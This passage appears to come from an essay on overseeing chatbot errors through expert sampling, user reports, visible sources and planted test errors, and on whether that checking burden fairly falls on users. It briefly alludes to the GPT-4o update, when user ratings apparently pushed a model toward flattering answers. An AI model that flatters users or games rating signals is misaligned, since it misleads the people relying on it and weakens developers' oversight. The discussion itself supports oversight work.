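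Checking samples avoids part of the problem that Naito describes. Reviewers who must approve every output fall behind as the volume grows, but reviewers who only want to find common errors need about the same number of randomly chosen answers whether the chatbot gives a million or a billion. If one medical answer in 1,000 contains a particular error and doctors recognise it 80% of the time, they have a 91% chance of finding it at least once in 3,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, this takes 250 hours. If the error is in only one answer in 100,000, their chance falls to 2.4%, so they should concentrate on the subjects in which a rare error would do most harm.

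### Better sources, easier reports and planted errors

Doubling the share of errors that users notice increases the number of reports as much as doubling the share of noticed errors that they report. If users notice 5% of errors and report 10% of those, the first report arrives after an average of 200 users have encountered the error. Doubling either rate reduces that to 100. But noticing an error also protects the user who notices it, while easier reporting protects only later users.

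Visible sources can help people notice errors, although the physicians in the earlier study accepted wrong advice more often when it came with a citation. If people with more schooling are more likely to read the sources, or understand them better, showing sources might reduce errors for everyone while widening the education gap. A short quotation from the relevant law beside the answer would be easier for a tenant to use than a link to the whole statute.

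Developers can provide a reporting form where users say what is wrong with an answer. A thumbs-down might mean that the answer was false, rude, too long or unwelcome, and a developer cannot treat these alike. Separate options for "this is incorrect" and "I don't like this" would help, as would a space for users to explain how they know an answer is incorrect. Easier reporting will also bring in more mistaken complaints, so it works only if the developer employs enough people to investigate them.

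A developer could estimate how many errors users miss by planting some and counting how many are reported. If users report 0.5% of the planted errors, 50 confirmed reports of real errors suggest that there were about 10,000. This assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. A developer can't responsibly put false medical or legal advice into ordinary conversations, because someone might act on it before learning that it was a test. It could use volunteers instead, but they would probably look harder than usual, which would make the estimate of real errors too low.

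Each of these measures improves a different part of the process. Planting errors would be a sensible first step, because a developer could then find out whether users miss errors or notice them but don't report them. If users mostly miss them, a better reporting button will achieve little, and the money would be better spent on specialists.

### Is this the developer's job?

A reasonable objection to distributed oversight is that it makes users do the developer's quality control without pay. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people who work with AI should shift towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the system. An employer can make this part of someone's job and allow time for it, but private users do it in their own time, often while dealing with the problem that led them to ask, such as an illness or eviction.

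The objection is stronger if responsibility moves to users along with the work. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person overseeing a machine takes the blame for its failures without real control over it. A notice that tells users to check important information can have this effect. It is good advice, but it does not give a tenant the knowledge to follow it, and a developer could point to it when something goes wrong.

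But developers cannot do all the checking themselves. Only the tenant knows whether the lease has a fixed term and will learn what happens at the tribunal. A developer would have to intrude heavily on people's privacy to find this out. So it is reasonable to invite users to report what they alone can see, provided that the chatbot's safety doesn't depend on their reports. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

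Cost may still push developers to rely on users' ratings even for errors that users can't recognise, because ratings are almost free and arrive in huge numbers, while doctors and lawyers charge for their time. Once Article 26 applies, an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants will have to assign a competent person to oversee it, rather than leave that task to the applicants. The article places no such duty on a chatbot's developer when a tenant uses the chatbot at home.

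<!-- Note for the editor: three works named here were not among the pages supplied for this section and rest on general knowledge: Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021, with the Twitter cropping case) and Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022). Their figures should be checked against the originals. -->
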